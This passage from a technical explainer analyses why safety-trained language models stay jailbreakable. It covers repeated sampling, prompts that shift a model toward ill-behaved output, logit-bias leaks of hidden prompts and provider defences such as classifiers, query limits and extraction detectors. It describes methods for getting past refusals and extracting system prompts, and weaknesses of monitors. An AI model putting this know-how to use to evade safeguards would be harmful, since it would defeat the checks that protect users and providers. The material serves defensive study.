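The barrier $a$ depends only on the request, $h$ is an additional barrier drawn anew for each random change, and $T$ is the temperature. Five numbers per model describe how the barriers vary.

Attempts can also fail to be independent because replies to the same altered request share one value of $h$ in the formula, while each new alteration draws a new one. Suppose that half of all alterations give $p = 0$ and the other half give $p = 2\%$. An attacker who samples one reply to each of 100 alterations has a 63% chance of at least one success. With 100 replies to a single alteration, the chance is only 43%, because half the time the chosen alteration never works.

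Biroli fitted the model to results from up to 100 alterations per request and used it to predict results for up to 10,000. On two Qwen2.5 chat models, the predicted survival rates were typically within a factor of about 1.2 of the measured ones, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for an earlier statistical model. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, so a developer who extends a fixed power law from a small test will probably underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

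Earlier work also reported that survival eventually starts to fall exponentially. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. After enough attempts, only the hardest request is left, and its survival falls as $(1-p)^N$ with a single value of $p$. A larger test set would delay the start of the exponential fall.

The fitted barriers give a rough idea of what chat training does. The average barrier corresponds to a success rate per attempt of about 49% for the Qwen2.5 7B base model and about 1.2% for the chat version. The chat model's barriers also vary far more. Its success rate is about 7% for a request one standard deviation easier than average and about 0.2% for a request one standard deviation harder. But Biroli adjusted the strength of the random changes separately for each model, so the base and chat models may not have faced equally strong attacks. Most of the experiments also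 added noise to the model's internal representation of the words, which requires access to the weights. A check with altered characters gave results of the same form.

The absolute success rates are not very reliable, because repeated sampling gives the judge more chances to make mistakes as well as the model. The main judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, but in a blind check people agreed with only 14% of its flags, which implies that it wrongly flags about 3.8% of replies. If those errors were spread evenly, a set of 100 harmless replies would have a 98% chance of including at least one that the judge counted as a success. A stricter judge flagged 0.3% of replies, and people agreed with 79% of its flags. Under stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests never produced a harmful reply, though Biroli's formula still predicted the growth in success well.

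### Prompts that bring back a rare behaviour

Repeated sampling accepts the probability that training has left and tries to outlast it. A prompt can instead raise that probability, and Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some prompt always can. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

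$$P = wP_- + (1-w)P_+$$

The weight $w$ is small in a well-trained model. After a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the model continues as the ill-behaved part would:

$$\frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

If each sentence of the prompt is more typical of $P_-$ than of $P_+$, the second fraction grows exponentially with the number of sentences. Suppose $w$ is 0.59% and each sentence multiplies the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After three sentences, the ill-behaved part's weight is 71%. In a second model with $w$ at 0.00225%, six sentences bring it to 79%. The lower $w$ means that an attacker who relies on sampling needs over 200 times as many draws, while one who writes a prompt needs only twice as many sentences.

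The theorem states that a prompt of

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{w}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the model's average behaviour within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved limit, on a scale from −1 to 1. The quantity $d$ measures how distinct the two parts are. It is a lower limit on the average KL divergence between their distributions for the next sentence, and it must hold however many ill-behaved sentences have come before. The ill-behaved part must also stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt.

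Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three defences, under somewhat stronger assumptions in the first two cases. If the developer places safety instructions before the user's text, the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker must write enough to outweigh the model's own well-behaved replies. If the provider draws $n$ replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs just $(\log n)/d$ more sentences. In this last case the defender does the sampling, so the theorems cover text prompts but not an attacker who repeats a request.

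For Llama models, the researchers estimate $\log(1/w)$ at 18 to 30 and $d$ at 5 to 20. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a required length of one to seven sentences, even though the ill-behaved part has a weight of at most about one in 66 million. In a test on Llama 2 13B Chat, the behaviour turned negative after about three sentences. But nobody can extract the two parts from a real model, so the researchers substituted a copy that they had fine-tuned to behave badly for $P_-$. They also tested traits such as agreeableness and anti-immigration views, and a model that adopts such an attitude within three sentences may still refuse to give dangerous instructions.

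The mixture also describes RLHF imperfectly. It treats prompt and reply as one stretch of text from the same source, so an ill-behaved prompt is evidence that an ill-behaved reply will follow. RLHF takes the prompt as given and trains only the reply, so it can teach a model to refuse precisely when the prompt looks malicious. The formula for the RLHF optimum gives a weaker version of the theorem. In the worked example, training at $\beta = 1$ divides the odds of the harmful reply over the refusal by $e^6$, or about 400. A prompt overcomes this if it would have made the starting model more than 400 times as likely to comply as to refuse. At $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is about 160,000. Such prompts may exist, but the formula doesn't guarantee that they are short, and the reward model might score compliance even lower for these prompts.

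Wolf and colleagues estimated that $d$ was about five times as high for the chat model as for the base model, so they conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct. If training cut $w$ from one in 100 to one in a billion and raised $d$ from 4 to 20, the term $\log(1/w)/d$ would fall from 1.15 sentences to 1.04. Repeated sampling would then take ten million times as many draws, but the prompt would not need to be longer. The evidence for the conjecture comes from two behaviours and an imperfect substitute for $P_-$, and Wolf and colleagues leave the question open.

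### The attacker's version of RLHF

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* that trained models stay vulnerable because attackers can solve the same kind of optimisation problem as developers. The attacker uses a second language model to write additions to a harmful request. The ideal attacker maximises a reward for harm minus a KL penalty that keeps the additions natural, and the solution has the same exponential form as the RLHF optimum. Drawing $N$ additions and keeping the most effective one approximates this ideal without any training. This attack involves both text prompts and sampling, since every attempt uses a new prompt.

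Their first theorem states that the gap in reward between this method and the best possible attacker is at most

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho_0)}{N-1}$$

where $\rho_0$ is the distribution of additions that the second model writes and $\rho^*$ is the best attacker's distribution. This cannot hold for the plain difference in reward without further conditions. Suppose that one addition in a trillion earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The KL divergence is then $\log 10^{12}$, or 27.6, so with 101 draws the formula allows a gap of at most 0.28. But 101 draws will almost never include the addition that works, so the true gap is almost 1. Sampling finds good attacks only if the second model writes them reasonably often.

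The other theorem concerns what Beetham and colleagues call the Safety-Net, the amount by which a safety-trained model falls short of a fully unsafe one after someone optimises it for harm. They prove that this margin is no larger than

$$\max_y\left(r_u-r_s\right)-\min_y\left(r_u-r_s\right)$$

where $r_s$ and $r_u$ are the safe and unsafe rewards for a reply $y$. The worked example provides a test. Let the unsafe reward be the safe one with its sign reversed, so that the harmful reply earns 4, the refusal −2 and the other reply 0. Optimising the safety-trained model for this reward with the same $\beta$ cancels the earlier training exactly and restores the starting probabilities of 40%, 10% and 50%. The average unsafe reward is then 1.4, against 4 for a model that always gives the harmful reply. The true margin is 2.6, while the theorem's limit is 12.

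This limit is so loose that a high value does not show that a model has a large safety margin, though a low value would show that the margin is small. The theorem also describes a change to the model's whole distribution, as retraining would produce, which a text prompt may not be able to achieve. The researchers' practical estimate of the limit tended to be higher for models that resisted attacks, with exceptions such as Pythia 7B, which scored high but was easy to attack. They acknowledge that their guarantees may not hold in real conditions.

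Their experiments are better evidence that repetition works than the theorems are. Averaged over six models, the attack succeeded on 33% of requests with one attempt, 60% with ten and 79% with 100. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 96% of requests to Llama 3.3 70B and 37% of those to GPT-4.1. The criterion was lenient. A reply counted as a success if roughly its first 30 tokens contained no refusal phrase, so some of the successes may have been useless or turned into refusals later.

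### Is jailbreaking unavoidable?

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reach a stronger-sounding conclusion by a different route. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as how to make a weapon, and a query, the wording around it. Their theorem covers attackers who can change only the query. For each harmful concept, they assume that the model can give $n$ different answers, nearly all of them either harmful or safe, and that safety training has not removed the harmful ones. They count a prompt as a jailbreak if the harmful answers together have at least a chosen probability $q$. This definition allows for repeated sampling, since an attacker needs about $1/q$ draws to get a harmful answer.

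The attacker can shift the model's output distribution by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem then puts the chance that a jailbreak exists at no less than

$$1-\gamma\,(1-\Phi)$$

The term $1-\Phi$ is an upper bound on the share of all possible output distributions that are safe and out of the attacker's reach. It shrinks when the attacker can shift the output further or when more of the possible answers are harmful. The factor $\gamma$ measures how strongly training concentrates models in that safe region, compared with picking a distribution at random. The probability is over the models that training might produce, not over repeated draws from one model.

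A small example shows how much the guarantee depends on $\gamma$. Suppose that a concept has nine harmful answers and one refusal, and that a model is safe if the harmful answers have a combined probability below 1%. Only $0.01^9$, or one in $10^{18}$, of all possible distributions over the ten answers are safe, so a model picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Developers train their models rather than picking them at random, and if training always ends in the safe region, $\gamma$ is at least $10^{18}$. Even without the approximation in the theorem, the guaranteed minimum chance of a jailbreak is then $1-10^{18}\times 10^{-18}$, which is zero.

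The same cancellation occurs whenever training reliably puts the model in the part of the safe region that the attacker cannot affect. The theorem shows that safety requires a very unusual output distribution, which safety training is meant to produce. Su and colleagues' conclusion that jailbreaking is unavoidable follows only if training fails to concentrate the model on safe answers to this extent. They do not measure $\gamma$ or $\epsilon$ for a real model, so the theorem gives no figure to compare with observed success rates. Their assumption that harmful answers survive training has better support, because these answers still have some probability at the RLHF optimum and appear in sampling experiments.

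### Changing what the KL penalty protects

Su and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a starting model that answers harmful requests. They propose a change for harmful prompts only. The penalty compares the model's reply to the harmful prompt $x$ with the starting model's reply to a safer version, $x_s$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x_s)\right)$$

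In the experiments, $x_s$ was the original prompt preceded by a reminder to follow ethical standards. The new optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x_s)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose that in the worked example the reminder changes the starting model's probabilities to 4% for the harmful reply, 60% for the refusal and 36% for the other reply. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal probability of the harmful reply falls from 0.59% to 0.015%. Repeated sampling can still succeed, but an attacker needs about 4,500 draws instead of 117 for an even chance of getting a harmful reply.

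Su and colleagues applied this change to DPO and compared average success rates over 11 types of prompt, including plain requests:

| Model | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| After ordinary DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| After modified DPO | 37.0% | 20.9% |

On HarmBench, the modified version reduced attack success three times as much as ordinary DPO did, but attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time. It lost little general ability, scoring 6.6 on a test of conversation, compared with 6.8 for ordinary DPO and 6.3 before preference training. The method requires knowing which prompts are harmful, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 Turbo label them. Safety got worse when they added the reminder to every prompt instead. They scored only greedy replies, so the results do not show whether the change makes rare harmful replies rarer, as the formula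 predicts.

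## Protection beyond RLHF

RLHF changes what a model is likely to write, but the provider that runs the model can also limit what users receive, which settings they can change and how many replies they can request. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data. None of these measures stops every attack that uses the output distribution, and most work only while the provider keeps the model on its own computers.

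### Which services still return probabilities

A provider can stop users from reading probabilities directly by not returning them, and the largest providers now mostly do this for their newest models. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature or top-p threshold. For the rest of the GPT-6 family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says developers should drop logprobs and temperature from their requests unless they have switched reasoning off. Developers can't do that with GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three can still return logprobs.

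Google has also reduced access to output probabilities. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, would return the log probabilities (logprobs) of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working on two newer models. A forum reply to J_Kvt in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* said this was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. For Gemini 4, Google Cloud's migration guide tells developers to remove temperature and other sampling settings but doesn't mention logprobs.

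Anthropic lets developers send requests to Claude in OpenAI's format. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs and logit bias among the settings that this interface ignores.

| Models | Logprobs | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Adjustable only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3 models | No | Google advises against setting it |
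| Gemini 4 models | Not mentioned in the migration guide | Developers should remove the setting |
| Claude 4.7 and later, in OpenAI's format | No | Fixed at 1 |

The logprobs that remain available are probably too few for inversion. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported getting the top 20 logprobs from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Even the top 100 barely helped the inverter in Morris and colleagues' truncation test. But Fu and colleagues showed that a few logprobs can still guide a search for text jailbreaks.

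Security may not be the reason for these restrictions. Google says it dropped the sampling settings because the model manages its own sampling for the best results, and OpenAI's rule depends on reasoning. The restrictions still block some attacks. An attacker who can't change the temperature or top-p can't use the varied sampling settings that succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat in over half of Qi and colleagues' cases. Developers who use Gemini 4 must also stop writing the beginning of the model's reply, which removes the simplest way to give a reply a harmful opening.

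Closing the interface also takes logprobs away from legitimate users, including safety evaluators and developers, whom Dong advised to use logprobs to build more reliable applications. A provider could give approved evaluators access that it denies to the public.

### Why a logit bias reveals hidden probabilities

A logit bias lets a user alter the output distribution, and the effect also reveals information about the original probabilities. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page that predates GPT-6, explains that the interface adds the bias to a chosen token's logit before sampling. Whether this changes the reply depends on how far that token was behind the most likely one.

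In the bakery example, "Hello" has a probability of 0.70 under both hidden prompts, so greedy decoding produces it under both. "Loan" has a probability of 0.03 under the bakery prompt and 0.12 under the bank prompt. The logit of "Hello" therefore exceeds that of "loan" by $\log(0.70/0.03)$, or 3.15, under the bakery prompt and by 1.76 under the bank prompt. If a customer adds 2.5 to the logit of "loan", greedy decoding produces "loan" under the bank prompt but still produces "Hello" under the bakery prompt. The customer can then distinguish the prompts from one word of output, even though the interface returns no probabilities.

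RLHF offers little protection here. When it raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.90 and lowers those of the other words in proportion, the customer needs a bias of more than 5.55 at the bakery and 4.16 at the bank, and OpenAI's interface accepts values up to 100. The difference between the two thresholds is still $\log 4$.

An interface that offers both logit bias and a few top logprobs reveals more, because users can bring any token into the visible list by giving it a large enough bias. In 2024, two research teams used this combination to learn about the models themselves. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final matrix $W$ of two small OpenAI models, up to a linear transformation, for under $20. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden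 state has about 4,096 numbers. Carlini's team told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

OpenAI still offers logit bias. A current help page describes it as available on "supported Chat Completions models" but doesn't list them. A provider could keep the feature but return logprobs calculated before the bias is applied, so that biasing a hidden token would no longer reveal its logprob. The text would still change whenever the bias exceeded the gap between that token and the most likely one, so a patient user could still measure one token at a time. Lowering the maximum bias would prevent users from measuring the least likely tokens this way, but it would also hinder developers who use large biases to ban words.

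A logit bias is a cruder way to suppress refusals than full control of decoding. It applies to fixed tokens throughout the reply, and the model can express the same thing with other tokens. In one of OpenAI's examples, discouraging "pot" may lead the model to write "saucepan". Similarly, a model that can't write "Sorry" may refuse in different words. Someone who controls decoding can instead respond to each token as the model proposes it.

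### Text-only output at temperature zero

Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof way to protect a hidden prompt is to return text alone and set the temperature to zero, so that repeating a question reveals nothing more. The provider would also have to disable logit bias.

Even this doesn't make the prompt safe, because an attacker can ask other questions and use a text-only inverter on the replies. Less varied replies are harder to invert, so setting the temperature to zero should still offer some protection.

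The advice has also become hard to follow. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any value below 1 in OpenAI's format. If the provider samples at random, users can collect many replies to the same question. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities from text sampled this way, which takes many queries. Withholding logprobs therefore makes the distribution harder to estimate but doesn't hide it completely.

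Setting the temperature to zero prevents an attacker from getting a rare harmful reply by repeating the same prompt, but the attacker can still reword the request.

### Classifiers that check the reply

A classifier that examines the reply can stop a harmful answer whether the user obtained it through a disguised request, a logit bias or repeated attempts. It doesn't help against inversion, which works from harmless replies or their probabilities.

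OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 models have classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity and biology, according to *Using GPT-6*. The classifiers run while the model writes and can pause it for several seconds to review the text. OpenAI warns that they may occasionally interfere with legitimate work, especially where defensive and offensive activity look similar at first. OpenAI says that since June 2026, developers have also been able to request moderation scores for the input and output along with a reply, and can decide for themselves what to block.

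OpenAI's guide gives no error rates, but Anthropic published some for an earlier system. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, using synthetic examples based on written rules about what to allow. The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

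A classifier also increases the number of attempts an attacker needs when sampling repeatedly. If it misses a share $m$ of harmful replies at random, the chance that one attempt succeeds falls from $p$ to $mp$. The figures from Sharma and colleagues correspond to an $m$ of about 5%. In the worked example at $\beta = 1$, where $p$ was 0.59%, an attacker would then need about 2,300 draws for an even chance of success, up from 117 without the classifier.

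This calculation is optimistic, because classifiers don't miss harmful replies at random. If a classifier misses one reply in a certain language or format, it will probably miss others like it, and an attacker who discovers the weakness can keep using it. The synthetic attempts were also a fixed set, while a real attacker learns from failures. The monitor that Guo and colleagues added to their specially trained GPT-5 Mini reduced the success of people who could adapt by only about 40%. The models, tasks and classifiers differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much adaptation matters, but it is a reason not to rely on the 4.4% figure.

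Hidden prompts need a filter that looks for leaks instead of dangerous content. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing approaches. One blocks replies that overlap with the protected text, which can catch a verbatim copy but may miss a paraphrase or an encoded version. The other, PromptKeeper, tests how likely the model was to write the reply. If the result suggests a leak, it generates a new reply with a dummy prompt instead of the real one.

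PromptKeeper uses output probabilities for defence, but a strict version would face the same conflict as RLHF. A filter that replaced every reply containing evidence about the prompt would keep the prompt secret, but customers would get answers from an assistant with no instructions. The provider therefore has to choose how much evidence a reply may contain.

### Limits on the number of queries

A limit on queries works best against repeated sampling when training has already made the harmful reply rare. Suppose a provider allows each account 100 attempts a day, and each attempt has probability $p$ of producing the harmful reply. If $p$ is 0.59%, an attacker has a 45% chance of success on the first day. If $p$ is 0.00225%, the attacker needs about 310 days for an even chance, or 310 accounts for one day. The limit's strength therefore depends on how well the provider can tell when many accounts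 belong to one person.

Charging for output is a weak substitute for limiting the number of replies. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.50 per million output tokens and GPT-6 Sol costs $10. At those prices, 31,000 replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $8 with Luna and $155 with Sol, excluding input. These models may be much less likely to give a harmful reply than the model in the worked example, but a determined attacker could afford far more than 31,000 replies.

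Providers also differ in how many replies a single request can return. OpenAI's older reference page lists a maximum of 128, Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface allows one, and Google tells Gemini 4 developers to remove requests for more than one. Lower limits make sampling less convenient, but an attacker can send more requests.

Counting attempts per person is harder when people use the model through another company's product, because the provider may see only that company's account. OpenAI therefore asks developers to send a stable, anonymised identifier for each user. Since June 2026, a dashboard has shown developers which identifiers had requests blocked. The identifier could link a thousand attempts by one user if that user can't register again.

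### Detecting attempts to extract a prompt

Extracting a hidden prompt through text may take several questions, none of which looks suspicious alone. For example, a customer might ask the bakery's assistant about its guidelines and later ask for their precise wording. Nayan and colleagues' system, AdvGuard, looks for patterns across such questions. It uses only the user's queries, so it doesn't need the hidden prompt or the model's replies.

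1. A small language model scores each query and blocks those that are obviously attempts at extraction.
2. AdvGuard converts each remaining query into a vector that represents its meaning. It finds the most similar earlier query in the session and links the two if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. A statistical test picks out groups of queries with unusually strong links.
4. A neural network for graphs classifies each of these groups as an attack or as ordinary use. It works on the links and how they connect, because a customer who rewrites one question several times can also produce many similar queries.

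Across four families of attack and five kinds of ordinary use, AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of at most 3.4%. It also detected nearly all attacks from families left out of its training. When placed in front of models under attack by two automated methods that adapt to the replies, it reduced exact leaks to 0% to 1% and partial leaks to 1% to 9%. The check took about 33 milliseconds per query.

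A false-positive rate of 3.4% could still be a problem for a busy service. If one query in a thousand belongs to an attack and the rate applies to single queries, 100,000 queries would produce about 3,400 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. Blocking every flagged query would mostly affect honest customers. The rate was lower in some of the tests, and a provider could respond to an alarm with a milder measure than blocking.

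AdvGuard assumes that the attacker uses one session and one account. It also looks for behaviour typical of extraction, whereas a text inverter can work from ordinary customer questions. The published tests cover attempts to make the model disclose its prompt, so they don't show that AdvGuard would detect this kind of inversion. It might detect someone sending the same question hundreds of times, since identical queries have the highest possible similarity, but nobody appears to have tested this.

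### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the starting model never learns it. If the starting model is less likely to give a harmful reply, the model at the RLHF optimum is also less likely to give it.

Suppose that in the worked example filtering lowers the harmful reply's starting probability from 40% to 0.4%, and the difference goes to the harmless "other" reply. At $\beta = 1$, RLHF then leaves the harmful reply at about 0.0045% instead of 0.59%, so an attacker needs about 15,000 draws instead of 117 for an even chance of getting it. Filtering helps more against an attacker who alters decoding. Perfectly canceling the effect of RLHF returns the harmful reply to 40% without filtering, but only to 0.4% with it.

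The attacker could still force the model to begin compliantly. A model that lacks the knowledge would probably continue with something plausible but wrong, and an attacker who needs the instructions may not be able to tell. Tests of filtering therefore need a judge that can check whether the content is correct.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. By comparison, Qi and colleagues needed only six training updates to undo most of Llama 2 7B Chat's refusals. The first experiment tested knowledge and the second tested willingness to answer, but the difference is large enough to suggest that missing knowledge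 is much harder to restore than a suppressed reply.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in their input, for example through a search tool. Filtering is also less suitable for subjects where harmful and useful knowledge overlap. A model trained without information on how software attacks work would be little help to someone defending a network. Filtering can't protect hidden prompts, because these enter the model as input after pretraining.

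### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose the software that runs it. One option is TGI, which a contributor to *Add scores output from TGI* explains returns log probabilities for the generated tokens and can include those of the top alternatives. Users can also change the logits, draw as many replies as their hardware allows and leave out every classifier. Interface restrictions, query limits and outside filters therefore don't protect open-weight models from their own users. Data filtering and training that deepens alignment still have an effect because they shaped the weights, although further training can weaken both.

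If a company such as the bakery runs an open-weight model on its own server, its customers see only what the server returns and can't switch off its filters. But an attacker can download the same model and, without alerting the bakery, collect the full distributions for millions of known prompts, which is the data needed to train an inverter. The bakery can still withhold logprobs, so the attacker sees only the text.

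### Keeping secrets out of the prompt

For hidden prompts, the simplest protection is to leave out anything that would cause harm if a user learned it. Sahu and colleagues reduced leaks from their test prompts, without retraining, by having a reasoning model rewrite the instructions, but a password can't leak from a prompt that doesn't contain it. OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists system prompt leakage among ten major risks for language-model applications.

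In practice, this means giving the secret to ordinary software. If the bakery's assistant places orders with a supplier, a separate program can hold the supplier's password and send the orders without showing the model the password. If only some customers are entitled to a discount, the program can check who they are before it passes the discount to the model, so the prompt doesn't need a secret code or an instruction about who may have it. The same applies to documents the software retrieves during a conversation, because they become part of the model's input and can affect its output probabilities just as a system message does.

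Some companies sell products whose main value is the prompt, such as carefully written instructions for an AI tutor. They can't remove the instructions without losing the product. Withholding logprobs and monitoring queries can make an exact copy harder to obtain, but a persistent user will probably still learn roughly what the instructions are.
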